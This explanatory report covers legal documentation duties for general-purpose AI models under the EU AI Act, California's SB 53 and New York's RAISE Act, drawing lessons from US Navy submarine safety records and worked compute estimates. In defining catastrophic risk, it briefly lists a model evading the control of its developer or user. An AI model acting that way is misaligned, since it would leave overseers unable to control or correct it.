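# Legal documentation and record-keeping duties for general-purpose AI models

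## Which laws make AI developers keep records, and whom do they bind?

Documentation duties for general-purpose AI models are legal requirements for companies to record how they built and tested a model, keep those records, and show them to regulators, customers or the public. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The laws that matter most for the companies that make these models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

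Before any of these laws took effect, developers already published records of this kind, including system cards, which report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses and limits severe risks. In the findings that open *SB 53* (2025), California lawmakers credited the major developers with making such frameworks an industry practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". New York's lawmakers reused both sentences almost word for word. "Objective" is a demanding standard, since it suggests a record that someone outside the company could check. How close the laws come to meeting it depends first on which developers they bind.

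### The three laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers banned uses of AI, high-risk systems and, in Chapter V, general-purpose models. It calls a company that places a model on the EU market a "provider" and a company that builds a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider". According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, every provider must prepare a technical file on the model, give information to downstream providers, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act puts much of this in general terms, and a separate document, the Code of Practice of July 2025, details one way to comply.

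California's law, SB 53, is narrower and covers only the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents to the state.

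New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed from California's SB 53 but now closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after reaching a deal to amend it, and her signing memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the amendments to 27 March 2026 and says they brought the act into line with California's. The amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) repeats whole paragraphs of SB 53, including definitions. Illinois has since added its own law on large AI developers, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

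### Thresholds and definitions

The European duties apply once a model reaches the EU market, wherever its maker is based. Selling access to the model counts, as does selling a product that contains it. If a company offers a model only outside Europe, but a downstream provider builds it into a system and brings that system to the EU, the Future of Life Institute thinks the Act probably still covers the model's maker. It bases this view on one of the Act's recitals, and nobody has yet tested it. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. Such a licence also exempts them from keeping the technical file and informing downstream providers, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

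That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that stems from the abilities of the most capable models. Because this risk is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetical steps, such as multiplying two numbers). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, but may contest the presumption. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to a model that belongs in the class.

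California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. Both define a "foundation model" much as the EU defines a general-purpose one: it is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training uses more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change the developer makes. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, so the law can apply to a company before it has a finished model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

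Because these thresholds differ, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls in the EU's strictest class but outside both state laws, whatever its developer's revenue. A start-up with a 10^26-operation model and $100 million in revenue is a frontier developer under the state laws. It must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. In both statutes, the civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up faces little risk of state punishment if it fails to meet its duties.

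The state laws also have a narrower idea of danger. Their term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
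- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination or damage to elections, which could count as systemic risks in Europe, would not by themselves meet this definition.

New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no equivalent territorial clause. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

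All of these compute thresholds depend on a number that the developer is best placed to know, so for now a company's own calculation largely determines whether it must keep the stricter records. In the EU, the provider itself notifies the Commission. An open letter summarised in November 2026 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complained that the most demanding European obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. California's lawmakers saw the problem too. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, their "external verifiability", meaning whether anyone besides the developer can tell who is covered.

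### When the duties begin

The dates fall over two years:

- **2 August 2025:** the EU duties begin for models that reach the market from this day on.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect in California.
- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission gains the power to enforce the EU duties.
- **1 January 2027:** the RAISE Act takes effect in New York.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the EU market before August 2025 must comply.

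For its first year, the European regime had obligations but no means of enforcing them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent that year collecting information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Wilson Sonsini and the Future of Life Institute both give 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older models. At the end of 2026, a provider whose model came out in spring 2025 can therefore still lack a compliant file without breaking the law.

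The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the EU's AI Act. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, and entered into force three days later. It is best known for delaying the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Wilson Sonsini states that it did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for the duties on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the other changes as new prohibited practices, a wider legal basis in data-protection law for detecting bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. On these accounts, the documentation duties for general-purpose models did not change.

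The AI Office's larger role does affect model providers, though. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore has one supervisor for both.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

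Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies and other interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The law firm Paul, Weiss says the Code creates no binding obligations of its own and serves as guidance on duties the Act already imposes.

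Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Commentators sometimes write that signatories also enjoy a "presumption of conformity", meaning that a regulator must treat them as compliant until it can show otherwise. The Act instead attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Future of Life Institute reads the law the same way, and its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU make the final decisions on copyright.

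Signing the Code still has practical benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other routes. The Commission has also said, in its guidelines for providers, that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Signatories therefore know in advance what the regulator will look at, though they have no guarantee that the regulator or a court will be satisfied with what it finds.

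Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies were among the first signatories just before the August 2025 deadline. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on it either.

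The Code specifies documents such as a standard form for the technical file and, for each model with systemic risk, a Model Report on safety and security. A provider that has not signed the Code has the same underlying duties under the Act but may record its compliance in its own format, which makes its file harder to compare with a competitor's.

### Who receives the records and who enforces the laws

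In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office monitors compliance. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, can ask the Commission to act, and downstream providers can complain to the AI Office.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. New York has created an office called DIGIT within its Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027 and help fund it. DIGIT may also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could require more records without a new statute. California's SB 53 gives no state agency such a general power. New York's Attorney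 General, Letitia James, is also responsible for seeking penalties for false or missing documents. She announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Whom it binds | Main records | Who receives them | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers that place a model on the EU market, with an exemption for some open-source files | Model documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | AI Office on request, downstream providers, the public (training summary) | European Commission, through the AI Office |
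| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 operations | The same, plus evaluations, risk assessments and incident reports; under the Code, a safety framework and a Model Report | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with more duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers also a safety framework and summaries of internal-use risk | The public, Office of Emergency Services | California Attorney General |
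| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a registration statement from large developers | The public, DIGIT office | New York Attorney General; DIGIT for registration |

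## What makes a record evidence and not just a description?

California's lawmakers asked for "objective" reporting on AI models but did not define the word. The US Navy has a working definition. Its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, uses "objective quality evidence" to decide whether a submarine is safe to dive. NASA (2002), in a report on the Navy's methods, defines this as any statement of fact, in numbers or words, about the quality of a product or service "based on verifiable observations, measurements, or tests". An inspector's note that a particular weld has no visible cracks can qualify, but a foundry's assurance that its steel is excellent cannot, because it refers to no observation that another person could verify.

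### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher, a nuclear-powered submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The exact cause is unknown. Sullivan gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

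The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Of those joints, 14% were below standard. If the untested joints were similar, more than 400 in total were defective. The Navy therefore had a highly relevant measurement before the final dive, but it covered less than 5% of the joints, and the Navy put the schedule ahead of testing more.

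The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The programme covers only keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. By the time of Sullivan's testimony, it had never lost one with SUBSAFE certification. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. SUBSAFE changed design and working practices as well as record-keeping, so better records can explain only part of this improvement.

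### The records behind one pipe joint

A welded joint in a submarine's seawater pipe shows how the system works. The technical branch of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which oversees the building and maintenance of submarines, first sets the requirements for such joints. According to NASA, submarine project managers cannot relax these requirements without a formal request to that branch. The Navy writes the requirements into the shipbuilder's contract, so the builder knows in advance what the joint must withstand and cannot lower the standard.

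The metal arrives with the supplier's data on its chemistry and strength. NAVSEA's welding standard requires the builder to compare those data with the specification and to sample the metal to check that they are reliable. Such records refer to a particular batch. For example, ASC's *Objective Quality Evidence Definitions* (2025), a list from an Australian submarine builder, includes a heat-treatment record for one type of bronze. In it, the supplier states that the batch used in the delivered item was heat-treated according to a named defence standard.

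The Navy's *Welding/Weld Repair Audit Checklist* (1999) lists three conditions to meet before welding starts: an approved procedure, a welder qualified for that type of weld, and a joint that matches the drawing. An inspector then examines the finished weld with a non-destructive test, such as ultrasound, which can find flaws without cutting the metal. For each weld that needs such a test, the builder must record at least the joint's identity and design, the base metal and the filler metal. The records must also allow an inspector to trace a joint to its papers, and an engineer to trace a bad batch of metal to the joints made from it.

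The worker signs to certify that the work met the requirements. An independent reviewer checks the evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. If someone corrects an entry, the change should be visible. A Navy checklist for auditing suppliers, *Supplier Control of Objective Quality Evidence*, gives the example of a single line through the old entry, with initials and a date.

Before the submarine goes to sea, NAVSEA's SUBSAFE office audits a sample of the records and inspects some of the installed equipment. The office is separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. After a major overhaul, it also traces the evidence for at least three critical components in depth. The project's manager then presents the complete package to a certifying official, with the SUBSAFE office and the technical branch present. Any of them can stop the process until an issue is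 resolved. If a later repair disturbs the joint, the people who authorise, perform and certify the new work must sign for it again.

### When a record is missing or false

Sullivan says the Navy cannot certify work that lacks objective quality evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The technical branch can approve exceptions, but it must assess the risk, and the waiver becomes part of the evidence.

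The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) shows that day-to-day practice is less dramatic. In 2025, NAVSEA auditors found that the office managing attack submarines had not properly retained serialized (individually numbered) records. By April 2026, the office had found the cause but completed only about three quarters of the correction, and NAVSEA had extended its deadline to the end of May. The evaluation does not mention any submarine staying in port because of the lapse.

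Problems that affect a submarine's certification are more urgent, and the crew must fix them before the submarine next sails. In June 2023, auditors from the squadron in charge of USS New Hampshire judged its SUBSAFE programme below standard and found six deficiencies, two of which affected its certification. The crew dealt with all six by the deadlines.

False records are harder to catch than missing ones. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes a fraud that lasted about three decades. Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy. The steel went into parts for 30 submarines. The fraud came to light in 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered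 test cards.

Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine, and the foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million to settle civil claims. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines. An auditor who only compares a certificate with a specification will pass a competent forgery. Detecting the forgery requires checking the original test data or retesting the steel.

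### Five questions for any safety record

The Navy's practice, including its failures, suggests five questions that apply to an AI model as well as to a weld:

1. Is the claim specific? The record of a joint identifies the joint, the metal and the test. A record about an AI model needs to identify the version, because developers often go on changing a model after they test it.
2. Was the pass mark fixed before the test, and by whom? A company that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pass.
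3. Is the underlying record kept unaltered? For an AI model, this means the transcripts of what the model wrote and the grades it received, as well as the final score.
4. Can someone independent see it or repeat the test? The foundry's customers had certificates, but the evidence of fraud was on test cards in its own laboratory.
5. Does anyone answer for it if it is false or missing? Submarine workers sign their names, and Thomas went to prison.

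Suppose a company writes, "We tested the model and judged the risk acceptable." This describes a decision that outside readers can only take on trust, even if the statement is true and the work behind it was excellent. They cannot tell which model the company tested, for what danger, or what result it would have considered unacceptable. Readers also cannot tell whether the company kept the results or whether anyone else can see them.

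Suppose a company writes: "Version 2.1 correctly answered 212 of the 400 questions (53%) in our virology test set. Our safety framework, published four months earlier, requires extra safeguards at 60%. We have kept all 400 transcripts." This claim is specific, and the company set the threshold before the test. A reader can also use the sample size to estimate how much of the result could be luck. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 400), or about 5 percentage points. The model's true score on such questions is probably between 48% and 58%, below the threshold. With only 40 questions and the same score, the margin would be about 15 points, and the true score could plausibly be above 60%.

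The second statement still leaves some of the five questions unanswered. The company chose the 60% threshold itself, whereas a shipbuilder has to meet the Navy's. The transcripts are of little use to outsiders unless a regulator or an external evaluator can obtain them or rerun the test. A reader also cannot tell from the statement whether anyone would face a penalty if the figures were wrong.

### Following a procedure and being safe

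A record can pass all five tests and still be weak evidence of safety. Sullivan describes objective quality evidence as proof that people took deliberate steps to comply with requirements. Such evidence is about procedure, and it supports a conclusion about safety only if the requirements are good. A welder's qualification shows that the right person did the work, while an ultrasound result is evidence about the weld itself. Similarly, the minutes of an AI safety committee are evidence about procedure, while the results of a serious attempt to get dangerous help from a model are evidence about the model.

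SUBSAFE uses functional audits to examine an organisation's policies and working practices, and certification audits to examine the evidence for one particular submarine. The inspector general's 2026 evaluation is mostly about procedure. The evaluators interviewed officials, visited three submarines and read audit reports. They also read four maintenance files from two of the submarines, but could not obtain those of the third, USS Oregon, because it had gone to sea with the files on board. They concluded from the Navy's several layers of oversight that it could be reasonably confident in the submarines' safety. That inference is sensible, but oversight is weaker evidence of safety than testing the valves.

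The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, shows how badly such an inference can fail. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured file meant to show that a system is acceptably safe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had compiled it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the file as paperwork to complete. Having an independent adviser did not help, because QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly.

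Reviews of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, in the mid-1980s, after a series of incidents and breakdowns, found that past success had made people careless and that they were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy set up a more independent audit office in 1985.

A strong objection to comparing pass marks is that submarine parts have agreed specifications and AI models mostly do not. Engineers know how tough a submarine's steel must be, but there is no agreed figure for how much virology knowledge a model can contain before it becomes dangerous. As NASA explains, the Navy bases the specification for each new class of submarine on those of earlier classes, so it draws on decades of experience that AI developers don't have. The other four questions do not depend on an agreed pass mark. A company can identify the model version, keep the transcripts,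 let an outsider repeat the test and accept a penalty for false statements while experts still disagree about the pass mark. The Navy faced a similar gap with the Virginia class, its first submarines to rely mainly on computers for steering and diving. NAVSEA had to work out a basis for certifying the software, and its team wrote ten rules for the critical functions, above all to ensure that the software could never take control of the submarine away from the crew.

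## What must every model provider document under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write two descriptions of it, one for public authorities and one for the companies that build it into their products. This applies to small models as well as the most capable ones, unless the open-source exemption covers them. The Act lists the minimum contents of each description, and the Code of Practice turns the lists into a form.

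### What authorities and customers receive

Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to write and keep up to date technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results ..." (European Commission, *Article 53*). The provider must supply this documentation on request to the AI Office and to national competent authorities, the bodies that supervise AI in each member state.

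Section 1 of the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum a provider must document. About half of the list describes the model: its purpose, how it is distributed, its licence and acceptable use policy, its architecture, its inputs and outputs, and its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). The provider must also explain its main design choices in making the model, say where the data came from and how it selected and cleaned them, and state how much computation and energy it used. All this applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so providers can argue about how much detail is enough.

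Article 53 mentions evaluation results, but Section 1 of the annex does not list them. The annex covers them only in Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk. A provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore complete Section 1 without recording any test scores. Because the annex is a minimum and Article 53 still applies, a careful provider would include its results anyway.

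Under Article 53(1)(b), model providers must give downstream providers information that offers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own duties under the Act. The list of this information in Annex XII is more practical than the list for authorities. It includes how the model works with outside hardware and software, which software versions it needs, and how much text or other material it can take in at once. It omits computation, energy use, the amount of data and the reasons for design choices. It also includes no measure of performance, such as an error rate, though a company choosing a model would find one more useful than most of the listed items.

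### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the open-source exemption from both duties, a provider must release the model under a suitable licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption never covers models with systemic risk. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the reason for the exemption is that the Act's recitals treat a model published in this way as already highly transparent.

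The Commission interprets the conditions for the exemption strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a new agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version, but it loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own platform and users have to pay or look at advertisements. Requiring users' personal data in return for access also counts as charging for the model, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure.

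For some purposes, an open model is more useful than documentation, because anyone who downloads the parameters can count them and test the model without relying on the provider's description. But the parameters don't show how much data or electricity went into training, and an exempt provider need not record either for the authorities. The European Commission acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about training data, which is why exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

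### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose transparency chapter Oliver and Bommasani led, offers providers a standard form covering both annexes. Signatories must record all the information it lists but may use their own layout. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

To identify the model, the provider records its own legal name, the model's name and versions, and the dates of the model's first release and its release in the EU. It also supplies evidence of the model's authenticity "where available". If the model is a modified version of another company's, the provider names the original. The European Commission says that a company that modifies a model enough to become its provider needs to document only the modification, so the model's full documentation may be split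 between two companies.

**Architecture and size.** The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and another 100 for the design and the reasons for it. The form's example of an architecture description, "a transformer architecture", would fit nearly every well-known language model. Only the AI Office receives the parameter count to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers see a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

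**Distribution.** The provider lists the ways customers can get the model and says whether they receive its weights (the bulk of its parameters) or can only send it queries. It also gives the licence and lists any extra material it shares, such as training data or evaluation code.

**Uses.** The provider may describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts, in about 200 words. It may add up to 300 words on the kinds of AI system the model suits or doesn't suit. It also gives downstream providers short technical instructions and the hardware and software requirements.

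**Training process.** The recommended length is 400 words, tied for the longest on the form, plus 200 on why the company made its main choices. The form's three-sentence sample describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on human preferences. This is a fair outline of how many chatbots are made, but another company could not reproduce the model from it, and an inspector could test little of it.

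**Data.** Providers tick boxes for the types of data and their sources, which include web crawling, user data, public datasets and synthetic data (for example, another model's output). They then describe how they obtained, selected and processed the data. They have another 400 words to describe measures to detect unsuitable material, including illegal content and child sexual abuse material, and 200 for measures against bias. Both items cover methods "if any", so a company that took no such measures can complete them by saying so.

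**Computation and energy.** On the form, the provider reports training time, the number of operations, and the electricity used for training in megawatt-hours. It also reports the computation the trained model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). It may enter "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or cloud company has not supplied the information needed for an estimate.

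| Group | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Recommended words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, versions, dates, original model, evidence of authenticity | Same | Same, without evidence of authenticity | None given |
| Architecture and size | Architecture, input and output types, number of parameters | Architecture, input and output types, size range | Architecture, input and output types and limits, size range | 20 on architecture, 100 on design |
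| Distribution | Channels, licence, extra material | Channels, licence | Channels, type of licence, extra material | None given |
| Uses | Use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Same | Same, plus technical instructions | 200 on uses, up to 300 on systems, 300 on technical matters |
| Training process | Main steps and reasons for choices | Same | Nothing | 400 on steps, 200 on reasons |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, processing, checks, amount to two figures | Same, with amount to one figure | Types, sources, processing | 200 to 400 per description |
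| Computation | Days, chip-days, operations to two figures, method | Range of months, order of magnitude, method | Nothing | None given |
| Energy | Training energy, computation for a sample task, methods | Same | Nothing | 100 on the training-energy method |

The recommended lengths for the answers add up to about 3,000 words. Providers can write more, but a regulator would find it hard to complain that answers are too short when they follow the Code's own advice.

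There are good reasons to keep the file brief. Writing hundreds of pages on every small model would cost start-ups a lot, and few people would read them. A company choosing a model for a customer-service tool mainly needs to know its running costs, the inputs it accepts and its licence terms, which a few accurate paragraphs can cover.

### How long the file lasts and who can see it

The file must be complete when the model reaches the EU market. Under Measure 1.1 of the transparency chapter, the provider then updates it when the facts change, for example when it releases a new version of the same model. It keeps the old versions of the file until 10 years after the model went on the market. Because the period starts at the model's release, the provider may have to keep later versions of the file for only a short time. If a model came out in September 2025 and the provider replaced its file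 in September 2034, it would have to keep the replaced version for only one more year.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. OpenAI's customers, for example, can ask for model documentation through a web form called *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. The Code says that signatories should proactively give downstream providers their part of the file, and that downstream providers may request more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional, and can withhold trade secrets.

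Providers give the AI Office material from this file only when it asks. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities must request material through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another's model. Officials must keep what they receive confidential. The public has no right to see the file, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it.

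This arrangement protects trade secrets and spares the AI Office a large volume of paperwork. It also means that a provider can write a poor file and never be told that it is poor. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to August 2026, a year after the duty began.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it "as evidence of compliance with obligations in the AI Act", and protect it from "unintended alterations". Access controls and reliable backups would largely meet the last requirement. The measure does not directly address deliberate alterations, although the old versions would help an inspector spot them.

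The larger gap is that the measure applies to the documented information, meaning the answers on the form, and does not mention the training logs, data inventories or electricity bills from which those answers came. A company could delete the only records that would show whether it used 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and still keep its statement of that figure for 10 years.

### Checking the numbers against each other

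Suppose a provider documents a language model with 7 × 10^10 (70 billion) parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 (15 trillion) tokens. The model is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The guidelines from the European Commission give a standard approximation for such models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. From here, a reader can calculate what the other entries on the form should look like:

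- **Computation:** 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.
- **Chip time:** If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training takes about 1.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 4.4 million chip-hours.
- **Calendar time:** With 4,096 chips running together, that is about 45 days.
- **Energy:** At 1 kilowatt per chip, training uses about 4,400 megawatt-hours.

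The assumed speed is realistic. The European Commission uses a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and large training runs typically achieve well under that. At 40% of the peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

If the provider had entered 440 megawatt-hours, an official could calculate that either the chips were about ten times as efficient as expected, or one of the entries was false or had a misplaced decimal point. The official would then have good reason to ask for an explanation.

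*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a real model very close to this example. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.74 × 10^24 operations, which is 7% more than the approximation predicts. The report puts the main training run at about 6 million chip-hours. Its reported speed of 723 tokens per second per chip implies 5.8 million chip-hours for 15 trillion tokens, close to the reported total.

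The developers of Apertus estimate energy use at 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 560 watts per chip, but 6 million chip-hours at that power would use only 3.4. The figures differ because the energy estimate is based on 4,096 chips running for 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which allows for overheads, while the 6 million excludes failures, downtime and loading the model. The form has fields for the methods behind the computation and energy figures. Without that explanation, an inspector might be unable to tell a difference in method from an error.

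But entries can agree with each other and still be false. If the provider in the first example had trained its model on 2.4 × 10^13 tokens, the true total would be 1.0 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the much heavier duties for systemic risk. To avoid them, it could write 1.5 × 10^13 on the form and calculate the computation, chip time and energy from that number. An official could not detect this from the form alone and would need records that were not created for it, such as the cloud company's invoices, the data centre's electricity records or the original training logs.

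Outsiders have more information about the Apertus model because its developers published the weights, the recipes for preparing the data and other training material. With enough time, a researcher could rebuild the dataset and count the tokens. But Apertus appears to meet the conditions for the open-source exemption, so its developers probably did not have to prepare the file.

National authorities can check even less, because only the AI Office gets figures precise enough for a useful comparison. For the 70-billion-parameter model, national authorities would see a size of 50 to 100 billion parameters, an amount of data rounded to 2 × 10^13 tokens, and the order of magnitude of the computation. The size and data figures are compatible with about 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the systemic-risk threshold.

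Reported figures for training computation may be imprecise, because the European Commission accepts estimates within 30% for the Act's thresholds. A reported 6.3 × 10^24 could therefore mean anything between about 4.4 and 8.2 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for generating all 100, provided the data are not public. It may leave out computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training a larger model whose outputs helped train the model it is documenting.

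Article 53 lets the Commission set common methods for measuring computation and energy, to produce "comparable and verifiable documentation". The form is designed to work without them, so each provider explains its own method. On energy, *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports that the Commission has not received the standards it requested and that the detailed requirements remain undefined.

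### The five questions

This file is mostly descriptive. The form has no field for a safety threshold or even a test score, so an official cannot use it to judge how well a model performed. Providers fill in the same form for a small translation model as for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold, though the omission is easier to defend for the small one.

The Code also does not require providers to keep the underlying records. To check the numbers independently, the AI Office can compare them and ask for more information. Downstream providers see almost none of the numbers, and the public sees nothing. A downstream provider can at least try the model to check whether the description of its inputs, outputs and uses is accurate.

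The company, rather than a named person, is responsible for an inaccurate or incomplete file. The form has spaces for a date and a version number but none for a signature. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives providers some reason to describe their models accurately. Once a company has recorded a token count in a dated file, an inspector who obtains the training logs can check whether it was correct.

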